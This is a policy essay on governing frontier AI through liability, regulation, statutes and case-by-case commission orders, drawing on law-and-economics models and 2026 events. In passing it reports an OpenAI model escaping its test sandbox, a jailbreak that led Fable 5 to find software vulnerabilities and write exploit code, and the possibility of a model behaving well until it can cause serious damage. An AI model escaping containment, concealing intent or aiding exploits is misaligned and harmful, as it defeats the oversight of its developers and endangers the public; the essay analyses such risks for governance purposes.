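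Differences in knowledge favor liability for the details of one company's engineering, and regulation for dangers that all the companies face. A developer sees its own training runs, test results and security failures, while an official sees mainly what the developer reports, so liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party with the better information. But this argument assumes that the company knows how large the risk is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that companies don't. Companies that underestimate the danger then take even less care. An AI regulator could know more than the companies on some matters, because it could compare incident reports from every developer,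 and intelligence agencies could tell it who was trying to steal model weights.

Liability works worst when a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm in the coming year, and that its developer has assets of $100 billion. A precaution costing $5 billion would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Expected harm (the probability times the size of the harm) would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. Society would gain $8 billion at a cost of $5 billion, so the company should take the precaution.

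The company, however, can't pay more than $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, so its expected damages are $1 billion without the precaution and $0.2 billion with it. The precaution would cost $5 billion and save the company only $0.8 billion, so if it cared only about money, it would take the risk.

In Shavell's notation, the company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make the following total as small as possible:

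*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* is the chance that someone sues after one, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. Society would like to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company's goal is the same only if a lawsuit is certain and its assets at least equal the harm.

With these numbers, the company would need at least $625 billion before the threat of damages justified the precaution. Investors value some of the largest developers at more than that, and not just the $100 billion assumed here. But much of that value consists of expected future profits, which a catastrophe caused by the company's own model would probably destroy just as the victims tried to collect.

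A developer might also never face a successful lawsuit. Shavell gives the examples of health and environmental damage, which can be spread thinly over many people or hard to trace to its source. If criminals use an AI model to write malicious software, investigators may never learn whose model it was, and a court might hold only the criminals responsible. An accident on the developer's own servers would be easier to trace. A sufficiently bad catastrophe might leave nobody able to sue. In the example, if the chance of a successful lawsuit were one half, even a company with unlimited assets would save only $4 billion by taking the $5 billion precaution, so it would still refuse.

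Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend little on a risk until someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year, even when nothing happens. But a commission would have only five to ten frontier developers to watch. If it cost $500 million a year, also an invented figure, that would be a sixth of the $3 billion net gain from the single precaution above.

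Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk, since the same model can give one person bad tax advice and help another make a biological weapon. Liability can handle the bad tax advice, because the person harmed can identify the company and show what the mistake cost, and the company can pay. The argument for regulation applies to the catastrophic risks.

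### Would compulsory insurance help?

Legislatures sometimes require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance so that they can pay for harm they cause. Shavell (2005) gives driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking as examples.

The developer in the example wouldn't buy full insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because the victims bear the rest. If the law required full cover, insurers probably couldn't provide it. A requirement to hold $1 trillion in assets would exclude almost every developer, including the safe ones.

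Insurance for smaller amounts, perhaps up to $20 billion, looks more practical. The insurer would have a reason to charge careless developers more, but it could do so only if it could tell which ones were careless. That would require much the same technical knowledge as a regulator needs. The insurer would also have no reason to care about losses above the policy limit.

### How a regulator can make things worse

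A regulator can also require precautions that aren't worth their cost. Suppose the $5 billion precaution would cut the probability of catastrophe only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Expected harm would fall by $2 billion, so requiring the precaution would cause society a net loss of $3 billion. That loss is as large as the gain in the original example, so a regulator who can't tell which case applies should require the precaution only if the original case is more likely.

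In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so the best uniform standard is the one that suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then have to take too much care, and more dangerous ones can take too little. If the precaution worked well at one developer and poorly at another, requiring it at both would gain $3 billion at the first and lose $3 billion at the second. Liability would avoid this if both companies could pay in full for the harm they caused, because each would decide for itself whether to take the precaution.

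This objection is serious for uniform rules covering thousands of factories, but weaker for a handful of AI developers, because a commission could examine each developer separately and set different requirements. But the commission would also need good evidence about how well each precaution works, which would be harder to get.

### Filling the gaps in the law

A company also needs to know what the law forbids. Pistor and Xu (2003) argue in *Incomplete Law* that no legislature can foresee every harmful act, especially where technology changes quickly, so someone must have the power to fill the gaps.

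The theft of electricity illustrates this. In the late 19th century, some German households connected themselves to power lines without paying. The country's supreme court acquitted them because theft meant taking a thing, and the court did not consider electricity a thing. In April 1900, the legislature had to add a new offense to the criminal code. American and English courts were more flexible and asked only whether someone could appropriate electricity. But in 1993 an English court refused to extend the electricity rule to people who had fraudulently used telephone lines.

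The criminal law of theft left a gap because it was specific. Tort law has the opposite problem. It covers almost any damage to life or property, but nobody can be sure in advance which conduct a court will condemn. If a developer releases a model after testing it for two weeks, was that negligent? A court will answer only after the model has hurt someone and that person has sued. (Courts can issue injunctions before harm occurs, and Anthropic's draft bill relies on a judge's order, but somebody still has to bring the case.)

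A regulator can act earlier than a court. Pistor and Xu compare it to a police officer, who can stop a driver whose driving looks wrong even if the driver has broken no traffic rule. The officer can test for alcohol and keep the driver off the road, but only a court can convict. Similarly, a regulator can control who enters an industry, monitor companies, investigate on its own initiative and change the rules as it learns.

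Pistor and Xu don't recommend this for every field. They prefer a regulator when three conditions hold:

- the law is highly incomplete, often because the field changes quickly;
- officials can describe the dangerous actions in standard terms, so that rules and monitoring don't cost too much;
- the harm is large and falls on many people outside the company.

Pistor and Xu think regulators are justified for medicines, nuclear power plants and aviation. Courts are the right place for disputes about whether directors have betrayed their shareholders, because business decisions vary too much for standard rules and the losses usually stay within one company.

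Frontier AI clearly changes quickly, and a catastrophe would hurt people who had never dealt with the developer. The condition about standard terms is harder to meet. A regulator could describe how to store model weights securely, or require certain tests before a company uses a new model internally, but it couldn't be as specific about how to train a model that will never deceive its developer.

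Pistor and Xu recognize that the problem is greatest when the potential harm is large but legislators don't yet know which actions cause it. They suggest giving the regulator discretion to bring new activities under its control as evidence accumulates. Their example is the Securities Act of 1933, which lets the SEC "make, amend, and rescind" the rules it needs. The FRONTIER Act allows much less discretion because it lists the subjects on which the Under Secretary may write rules.

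Such discretion has drawbacks. Pistor and Xu (2004) note in a companion paper that enforcement before harm is expensive and that the regulator can make mistakes about what to stop. They also assume that legislators, judges and regulators all try to serve the public. They treat capture and corruption as important but secondary, because abolishing a captured regulator would bring back the original problem of weak enforcement. Setting these problems aside is a reasonable way to isolate one question, but it means the theory supports a regulator that serves the public and can't show that Congress would get one.

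### Can a powerful company defeat the courts?

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), Glaeser and Shleifer try to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulation during the Progressive Era, in the decades around 1900. Shavell's point about the ability to pay would suggest the opposite, because companies were growing richer and could pay larger damages. Glaeser and Shleifer drop the assumption that enforcement is honest and argue that rich companies could also subvert the courts.

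Glaeser and Shleifer's 2001 draft gathers historical evidence of how businesses put pressure on courts and legislatures. Railroad owners bought judges and legislators during the fight for control of the Erie railroad, and journalists accused Standard Oil of bribing witnesses and destroying evidence. Much of the pressure was legal, such as hiring better lawyers and delaying cases for years. The families of workers killed in industrial accidents received an average of eight months' pay, and about 40 percent received nothing.

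In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, regulation withstands this pressure better because it relies on smaller penalties. A company pays damages only if an accident happens, so the damages must be very large to make it take care. A regulator can fine the company for skipping a precaution, whether or not an accident follows.

In the earlier example, damages under strict liability would have to exceed $625 billion to make the $5 billion precaution worthwhile for the company. Under negligence they would have to exceed $500 billion, because the company could avoid all liability by taking the precaution. If an inspector had a 50 percent chance of noticing that the precaution was missing, a fine of just over $10 billion would be enough. If the company could defeat any penalty by spending $20 billion on lawyers, lobbying and delay, it would spend that much to avoid a $625 billion judgment, but it would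 install the precaution rather than fight the fine.

Regulation isn't always the best choice in the model. Where defeating the law is very expensive, courts do better because they don't force precautions on companies that don't need them. Where it is very cheap, no legal rule works and the government may as well do nothing. American judges are much harder to bribe now than in 1880, which weakens the comparison with AI, but delay and unequal legal resources are still problems. *The Failure of Judges and the Rise of Regulators* (Shleifer 2012) emphasizes the more general failure of courts to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. Expense and unpredictability are more plausible problems for an AI lawsuit than a corrupt judge.

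A reply on the website of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out that companies can subvert regulators too. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* concludes that neither courts nor regulators are better in every case. Glaeser and Shleifer could agree, since their model lets companies subvert both. But the reply's point limits their argument, because a commission with licensing powers could keep a model off the market and cost its developer many billions of dollars. The developer would then have as strong a motive to influence the commission as to defeat a large lawsuit. The advantage of small penalties therefore applies to routine inspections and fines, but much less to a decision about whether a company may release its main product.

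### The case for the common law

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies and worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, would rely on courts for now. *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, sets out a federal bill based on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Section 230, a federal statute, protects internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, but Ball argues that AI developers have no comparable protection. People can already sue them, so he sees no need for a new law to create accountability.

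Ball writes that frontier models can give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and that the danger is large enough to justify modest action. His bill would therefore require companies that spend heavily on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend their models to behave. The bill would also bar states for three years from passing new AI laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. He goes no further because, he argues, nobody yet understands AI well enough to write good detailed rules, and rules telling developers how to reduce the risks would probably cause more problems than they solved.

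An advantage of the common law is that judges see actual injuries and can adjust a rule in the next case, whereas a commission might write a rule against a danger that never appears. This case-by-case approach works well for harms that are frequent and small enough to pay for, such as bad advice from a chatbot. Publishing companies' safety plans would also help the courts, because a victim could show that a company had ignored its own plan.

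The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Judges learn from repeated cases, but the first case might bankrupt the company. Publication lets outsiders criticize a weak plan, but Ball's bill wouldn't force the company to improve it. His proposal would be enough if public criticism and fear of ordinary lawsuits also prevented the worst accidents. They might prevent some, since good security protects against small thefts as well as large ones, but a company would have little financial reason to buy expensive protection that mattered only in a catastrophe.

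### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has tried to solve this problem within tort law. In 2024 he proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In effect, the developer would pay in advance for a possible disaster whose victims it could never compensate. Weil would not require proof of malice or recklessness, which courts usually demand before awarding punitive damages. He also favors strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance.

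Suppose that near misses are 20 times as likely as catastrophes, and that the $5 billion precaution reduces both by the same proportion. The chance of a near miss falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. The company can pay for only $100 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it would have to pay the other $900 billion through near misses. With 20 near misses expected for each catastrophe, that is $45 billion per near miss. The precaution would then save the company 16 percent of $45 billion, or $7.2 billion, as well as the original $0.8 billion. The total of $8 billion equals the gain to society and exceeds the precaution's $5 billion cost, so the company would take it.

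This solution is ingenious, and it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. But it depends on near misses being common. If they were only five times as likely as catastrophes, each award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company has. Some catastrophes might happen without a near miss, for example if a model behaved well until it had the opportunity to do serious damage.

The court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, with no more data than a regulator and probably less expertise. The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss. If the near miss had cost its victim $100 million, a $45 billion award would be 450 times the loss. The Court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people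 outside the lawsuit, which makes it harder to make a company pay for a risk to the general public.

Weil's proposal therefore works best as a supplement. An incident like the Hugging Face breach, which had an identifiable victim, would give a court a concrete event to judge. An award larger than the victim's loss could encourage developers to take such incidents seriously, even if it fell far short of the amount the theory requires.

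### The case for detailed statutes

A legislature can act before anyone gets hurt, and it has the best claim to democratic authority. Voters can remove the members of Congress who wrote a law, but not federal judges or members of a federal commission. How much risk society should accept in exchange for better medicines or faster growth also depends partly on values, and specialists have no special authority on those.

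Detailed statutes also give companies certainty. Developers who could face heavy fines, and executives who could face prison, should be able to find out beforehand what is illegal. The German court that acquitted the electricity users applied this principle. And if Congress writes the rule itself, nobody can claim that it has handed its legislative power to unelected officials.

Londono (2026) makes a political argument for a modest statute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute. Londono sees the threat of a presidential veto as an opportunity for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londono may be right about what can pass, but that doesn't show such a law would be enough.

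Computing thresholds are a useful test of detailed statutes because they are precise and legislators have used them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act use the same number.

During those years, the amount of computing needed for a given ability fell. Suppose that better methods cut it to a third every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and about 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25. Meanwhile, cheaper chips could let many more companies train models above 10^26, including models that were no longer unusual. The law would then miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

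Legislators could amend the threshold, but Pistor and Xu observe that a full revision of a statute typically takes years. They could write an automatic adjustment into the law, such as lowering the threshold by a fixed percentage every year. That would help if progress were steady, but a sudden improvement in training methods would leave the threshold too high. A threshold based on spending would probably last longer, because it doesn't depend on how efficiently a company uses its chips, but it would miss dangerous models that are cheap to build.

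Frequent amendments would also give developers more chances to lobby for special treatment. In the 19th century, American legislatures created many companies by passing a separate bill for each, and companies sought advantages they couldn't get under the general law. After allegations of corruption, many states adopted general laws instead, and Delaware banned the special bills in 1897. An AI statute that covers five to ten companies already resembles those bills. Changing a threshold could bring a particular developer under the law or release it, and that developer would know which vote to lobby over.

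A legislature also can't avoid delegation by leaving out an agency, because any statute will have gaps and the legislature can only choose who fills them. If the statute requires "reasonable" safeguards, judges will decide what that means. If it lists specific safeguards, companies and judges will have to decide what to do about dangers those safeguards don't address.

Some rules, however, are well suited to a statute because they don't depend on the state of the technology and a commission shouldn't be free to abolish them. Congress can forbid developers to lie to inspectors or fire whistleblowers, require them to report stolen model weights promptly, and set maximum fines.

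### Combining regulation, liability and statute

Shavell's model supports using liability and regulation together in most cases. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and companies that pose a higher risk exceed it because they might have to pay damages. The standard can then be somewhat lower than it would be without liability, which spares the safer companies some unnecessary expense.

But this doesn't hold when companies expect to pay only a small part of the harm. Liability then gives them no reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator shouldn't relax it. Catastrophic AI risk looks like this case. The developer in the example would skip the $5 billion precaution if the standard didn't require it, however strict the rules on damages were.

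Liability could still help there. Shavell's model treats care as a single quantity, while a real developer chooses among many precautions. The company in the example would willingly buy any precaution that cost less than $0.8 billion and reduced the risk by the same amount, and it may know of some that no official has thought of. The company could pay in full for harms well below $100 billion, so liability would give it a much stronger incentive to prevent them.

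Congress could therefore write the lasting duties and the limits of the commission's power into a statute, and let the commission set the computing thresholds and technical requirements. Courts would still hear claims from injured people. Compliance with the commission's rules could count as evidence that a company had been careful, but it shouldn't be a complete defense. If it were, a developer that found a cheap way to make its model safer would have no financial reason to use it until the commission required it.

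## Should a commission write general rules or decide case by case?

A commission can set technical requirements by issuing a rule for all frontier developers, or by deciding what one developer must do and letting the others learn from the decision. Rules are clear and apply equally to competitors, but they can take years. A decision in one case can address a danger that nobody foresaw, but other companies may not know how it applies to them. American law mostly leaves the choice to the agency.

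### The two procedures

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out the usual steps for making a federal rule. The agency gathers evidence, publishes a draft and invites anyone to comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then revises the draft and publishes the final rule, with an explanation that answers the important objections. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major one. Opponents can sue to have the rule set aside, and the agency must repeat these steps to change it.

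In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 significant rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. GAO found in 2012 that an average workplace safety standard took more than seven years. Most rules are less contentious. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) studied a much larger set and found little sign that procedure delayed most of them. But a rule on how to test frontier models would affect some of the world's richest companies, so GAO's figures are probably the better guide. An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, though courts read that exception narrowly.

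Adjudication starts with a case against a particular company. At the FTC, the staff investigate and the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint. An administrative law judge, who works for the agency but not for its prosecutors, hears the evidence and writes a first decision. The commissioners can affirm or reverse it, and the company can appeal their order to a federal court. Under the FTC's procedural rules, the hearing is ordinarily set for eight months after the complaint, but the whole process can take almost five years if the company contests the case at every stage. Most companies settle much sooner.

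According to a casebook on the legal teaching site Open Casebook, a single rule settles what all competitors may do, while case-by-case adjudication suits problems the agency didn't contemplate when it wrote its rules. An agency can also attach conditions to a company's license, which bind that company without proof that it broke the law. It can also publish guidance on how it interprets the law, which needs no comment period and can appear within weeks. But guidance binds nobody, and a court can strike it down if the agency treats it as binding.

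### What the law allows

In the leading case on this choice, managers of a utility holding company bought some of its preferred stock while the SEC was reviewing the company's reorganization plans. The SEC found no fraud and had no rule against such purchases, but it refused to let the managers profit from them. In 1943 the Supreme Court overturned the SEC's decision because the agency had relied on earlier court rulings that didn't support its decision. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganizations, and this time the Court upheld it.

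In the second ruling, *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the choice between making a general rule and deciding a single case lies primarily with the agency. A decision in a single case may apply to past conduct, but courts must weigh the unfairness of that against the harm of letting the conduct stand. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted" (quoted in Laboratorium's *I Give Up*, 2003). An AI commission would face this objection more often than the SEC did, because new models keep producing problems that no regulator has seen.

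Lawson and Postell (2023) argue, partly from the justices' correspondence, that the Court meant to give agencies less freedom than later judges have assumed. Later judges have kept to the broad reading, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had decided that a company's buyers could join a union, and an appeals court said the board needed a general rule to change its policy on such employees. The justices disagreed and let the board proceed case by case, but noted that nobody faced fines or damages for having relied in good faith on the board's earlier position.

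The Constitution also requires fair notice before punishment. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two television networks because the agency had tightened its policy on brief indecency only after the programs aired. So an AI commission could use a new interpretation to order a developer to change its practices, but it would have a weak legal case for fining the developer for conduct that came before the interpretation.

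An agency also cannot use a case to announce a rule that applies only in the future. Most of the justices said so in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969). Justice William Douglas, dissenting from the result, quoted a warning by the law professor David Shapiro that a questionable rule is more likely to survive when it is buried in the facts of a case. Shapiro added that agencies seem freer to ignore their past decisions than their regulations. A developer that relied on a commission's decision about a competitor would therefore have less protection than one that relied on a rule.

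### The FTC's privacy settlements

The FTC has regulated companies' handling of personal data case by case since the late 1990s. Congress had not passed a general privacy law, and in 1975 it had made it harder for the FTC to write consumer protection rules by requiring hearings where interested parties could cross-examine witnesses. So the FTC brought cases under its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and nearly every company settled. A typical data-security settlement required the company to maintain a security program and get outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

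Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argued that these settlements worked much like judge-made law. They counted more than 170 privacy complaints and hardly any court rulings. But the FTC published its complaints and orders, and privacy lawyers studied them before advising clients. Early cases mostly concerned companies that had broken their own privacy promises. In later cases, the FTC objected to particular practices, such as storing sensitive data without encryption, whatever the company had promised. The FTC gradually gave a vague statute detailed content without issuing a single general rule.

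The main objection is that courts haven't tested the settlements. A company may settle even a weak case because a trial would cost more, and then no judge decides whether the FTC was right. The FTC may also list several security failures in a complaint and call them unreasonable "taken together", so other companies can't tell which of them would be enough on its own. Congress let the FTC seek fines from a company that wasn't part of a case but knowingly does what the FTC condemned in it, but only if the case ended in a litigated order rather than a settlement. The hotel group Wyndham, which hackers had breached three times, argued that it had lacked fair notice of what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, but agreed that Wyndham could have learned little about the law's requirements from other companies' settlement orders.

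LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, refused to settle with the FTC. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a company computer, which exposed a file containing personal details of 9,300 patients. The FTC issued its complaint in August 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed it in 2015, but in July 2016 the commissioners reversed him and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a "reasonably designed" security program.

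In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. The judges assumed that careless data security could be an unfair practice. But the FTC had not told LabMD to stop any specific practice, and a court asked to punish a violation would have had no way to decide what was reasonable. The decision still leaves an agency wide discretion over its orders. In *FTC v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court had said that the FTC may forbid both the exact practice it found and other ways of reaching the same illegal result. After LabMD the FTC began to write more specific orders, requiring measures such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training.

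Solove and Hartzog are right that a regulator can build up usable standards through settlements, but their evidence comes from an economy with thousands of companies that handle personal data, so one company's settlement was useful to many others. Under LabMD, Congress can require "reasonable" precautions in a statute, but an AI commission would have to specify those precautions when it orders a company to take them.

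### One requirement by several routes

Suppose a commission had existed during the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and the statute already required developers to take reasonable precautions against losing control of a model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was testing it. Requiring developers to isolate AI agents from the internet during tests would be a more modest response than a shutdown power.

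If the commission chose rule-making, its staff might draft a simple ban on internet connections. Commenters would soon point out that many agents write software during a test and need to download other software to do so. A developer might suggest keeping copies of those programs on an internal server, and a security researcher might reply that an agent could use that server to reach the outside. This exchange would improve the final rule, which would also cover developers that had never had an escape. But if the rule took the average time GAO found, the commission would issue it in the summer of 2030.

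In an adjudication, the commission would charge OpenAI with taking too few precautions. The hearing would produce detailed evidence about how the agent escaped, which might never come out in comments on a draft rule. After LabMD, the commission couldn't just order the company to isolate its agents "reasonably". It might order OpenAI to block all outgoing connections except those on a written list, to have two engineers approve any change to the list, and to try to break out of the sandbox itself before each major test. Google and Anthropic could read the decision, but they wouldn't have to follow it, and they could argue that their systems were different.

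If developers needed a license, the commission could add the same condition to every license. There are so few frontier developers that it could cover the industry within weeks by sending each one a letter. Guidance would be just as quick, and a careful company might follow it, but the commission couldn't punish a company for ignoring it.

| Route | What it delivers | How soon (estimate) | Whom it binds | How a company can challenge it |
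|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | One text for the whole industry | One to four years | Every developer it covers | Comments on the draft, then a lawsuit |
| Litigated order | Specific duties and written reasons | About three years, plus two for an appeal | One company | A hearing, then an appeal |
| Settlement | Specific duties, usually without a ruling on the law | Several months to a year | The company that signs | By refusing to sign |
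| License condition | A duty the company must meet to keep its license | Weeks to months | One license holder | A hearing or appeal, depending on the statute |
| Guidance | The commission's view of the law | Weeks to months | Nobody | Usually not, unless the commission treats it as binding |

If the commission imposed conditions on every developer at once, they would look much like a rule issued without public comment, and a company could ask a court to strike them down for that reason. Congress could deal with this by authorizing such orders for a limited period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a useful precedent in February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, when it ordered every operating nuclear plant to strengthen its security. It put security requirements based on those orders into a general rule in 2009. The orders made the plants safer in the meantime, but seven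 years would be much too long to wait for a general rule in AI.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The Trump administration tried a different form of case-by-case control in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and offered Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either version.

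News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

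Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into finding several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and later reported that all eight other models it had tried, including some weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

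The company ran those tests itself, so the government had good reason not to accept the results without checking them. But a commission could have settled the dispute within days by giving the same task to the other models. If the weaker ones succeeded, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to stop an attacker. The government never published a finding on the question.

The company had few procedural rights. Commerce had sent it an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that a particular export now needs a license. Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA, including its sections on rule-making, hearings and judicial review (see the statute's text on FindLaw). Commerce had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that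 public restrictions often follow them. The article calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

It's doubtful that export law reaches so far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, and that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't release a technology. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible at first sight, but noted that in January the House had felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but the restrictions ended a week later, leaving a court little time to settle the question.

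On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and on June 30 he lifted all the controls. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but gave no threshold that another company could use. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to major models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

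The filter also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. Security researchers and customers might have had useful things to say about that in a comment period. A competitor couldn't tell whether it too would have to promise computing power if someone found a jailbreak in its own model.

### Pressure on OpenAI

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a preview for a small group of customers. It shared their names with the government, which gave feedback. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to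 making it the long-term default. After tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this as approval from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that a June 2 executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. If the official is right, OpenAI had no decision to appeal, even though it had delayed a major product for about two weeks. Ten days after the same executive order, Anthropic had received a license requirement backed by criminal penalties.

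Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, the advocate of the common law, argued that the United States now had an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for quarreling with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. There is no proof of that motive, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published its reasons.

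The episode does show why governments like case-by-case control. Officials stopped the models within hours of hearing about a possible danger, and the restrictions lasted only 18 days. Ordinary rule-making could not have moved that fast. But a commission with emergency powers could act as quickly and then hold a hearing, so speed is not a reason to do without one. By July, Eastland and Cook reported, complaints about the improvised approach had led the administration to consider an independent regulator.

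### How frontier AI changes the choice

With so few developers, a commission would collect precedents slowly. Solove and Hartzog had more than 170 complaints to study. If each of ten frontier developers faced a new case every two years, the commission would need 34 years to bring 170, and it would probably settle most of them. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a plan for a supervised industry body, Thomas (2026) expects enforcement to consist mostly of examinations and negotiated fixes, with formal decisions only in rare disputes. That is a sensible way to fix problems, but it would produce very few precedents.

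There are few frontier AI developers, so a commission could practically write a separate order for each one. But it might treat two companies differently without a good reason, and this might go unnoticed because each company would know only its own terms.

The need for secrecy makes this worse, because a full decision about a jailbreak might teach criminals how to use it, and an order on protecting model weights could help someone steal them. But a commission can usually leave out the dangerous details and still give useful reasons. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 dispute describes what the jailbreak achieved, which other models could do the same and how the company responded, without printing the prompt. A commission could publish at least that much and let other developers' security staff read a fuller version in confidence.

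It would also help to have a common scale. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft looks at four things:

- how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
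- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

These are reasonable criteria, though companies that might lose a product would benefit from a lenient scale. A commission could adapt the draft, publish its own version as guidance and apply it to a few cases. If two competent testers gave the same jailbreak similar scores, the scale would be ready to go into a rule.

Because the technology changes quickly, a good rule also shouldn't depend on today's methods. A rule that required specific software for isolating an agent could be out of date before it took effect. A rule that required developers to keep an agent under test from reaching any system outside their control would last longer, but it would be harder to check, because an inspector would need to understand each developer's setup instead of looking for a particular program.

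### From principles to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators of frontier AI start with broad principles, such as a requirement that developers keep their systems safe and secure, and closely supervise how each company applies them. They said that as understanding improves, regulators should turn more of the requirements into specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities under a named protocol. Specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. The right balance between principles and rules could differ by subject.

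Their case assumes that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. All three assumptions still look largely right in 2026. But the approach also needs a regulator that can judge whether a company's methods satisfy the principle, which is why they called for governments to build expertise urgently. Without that expertise, a principle would let each company set its own standard. A company could also argue, as LabMD did, that it had no way to know what the regulator wanted.

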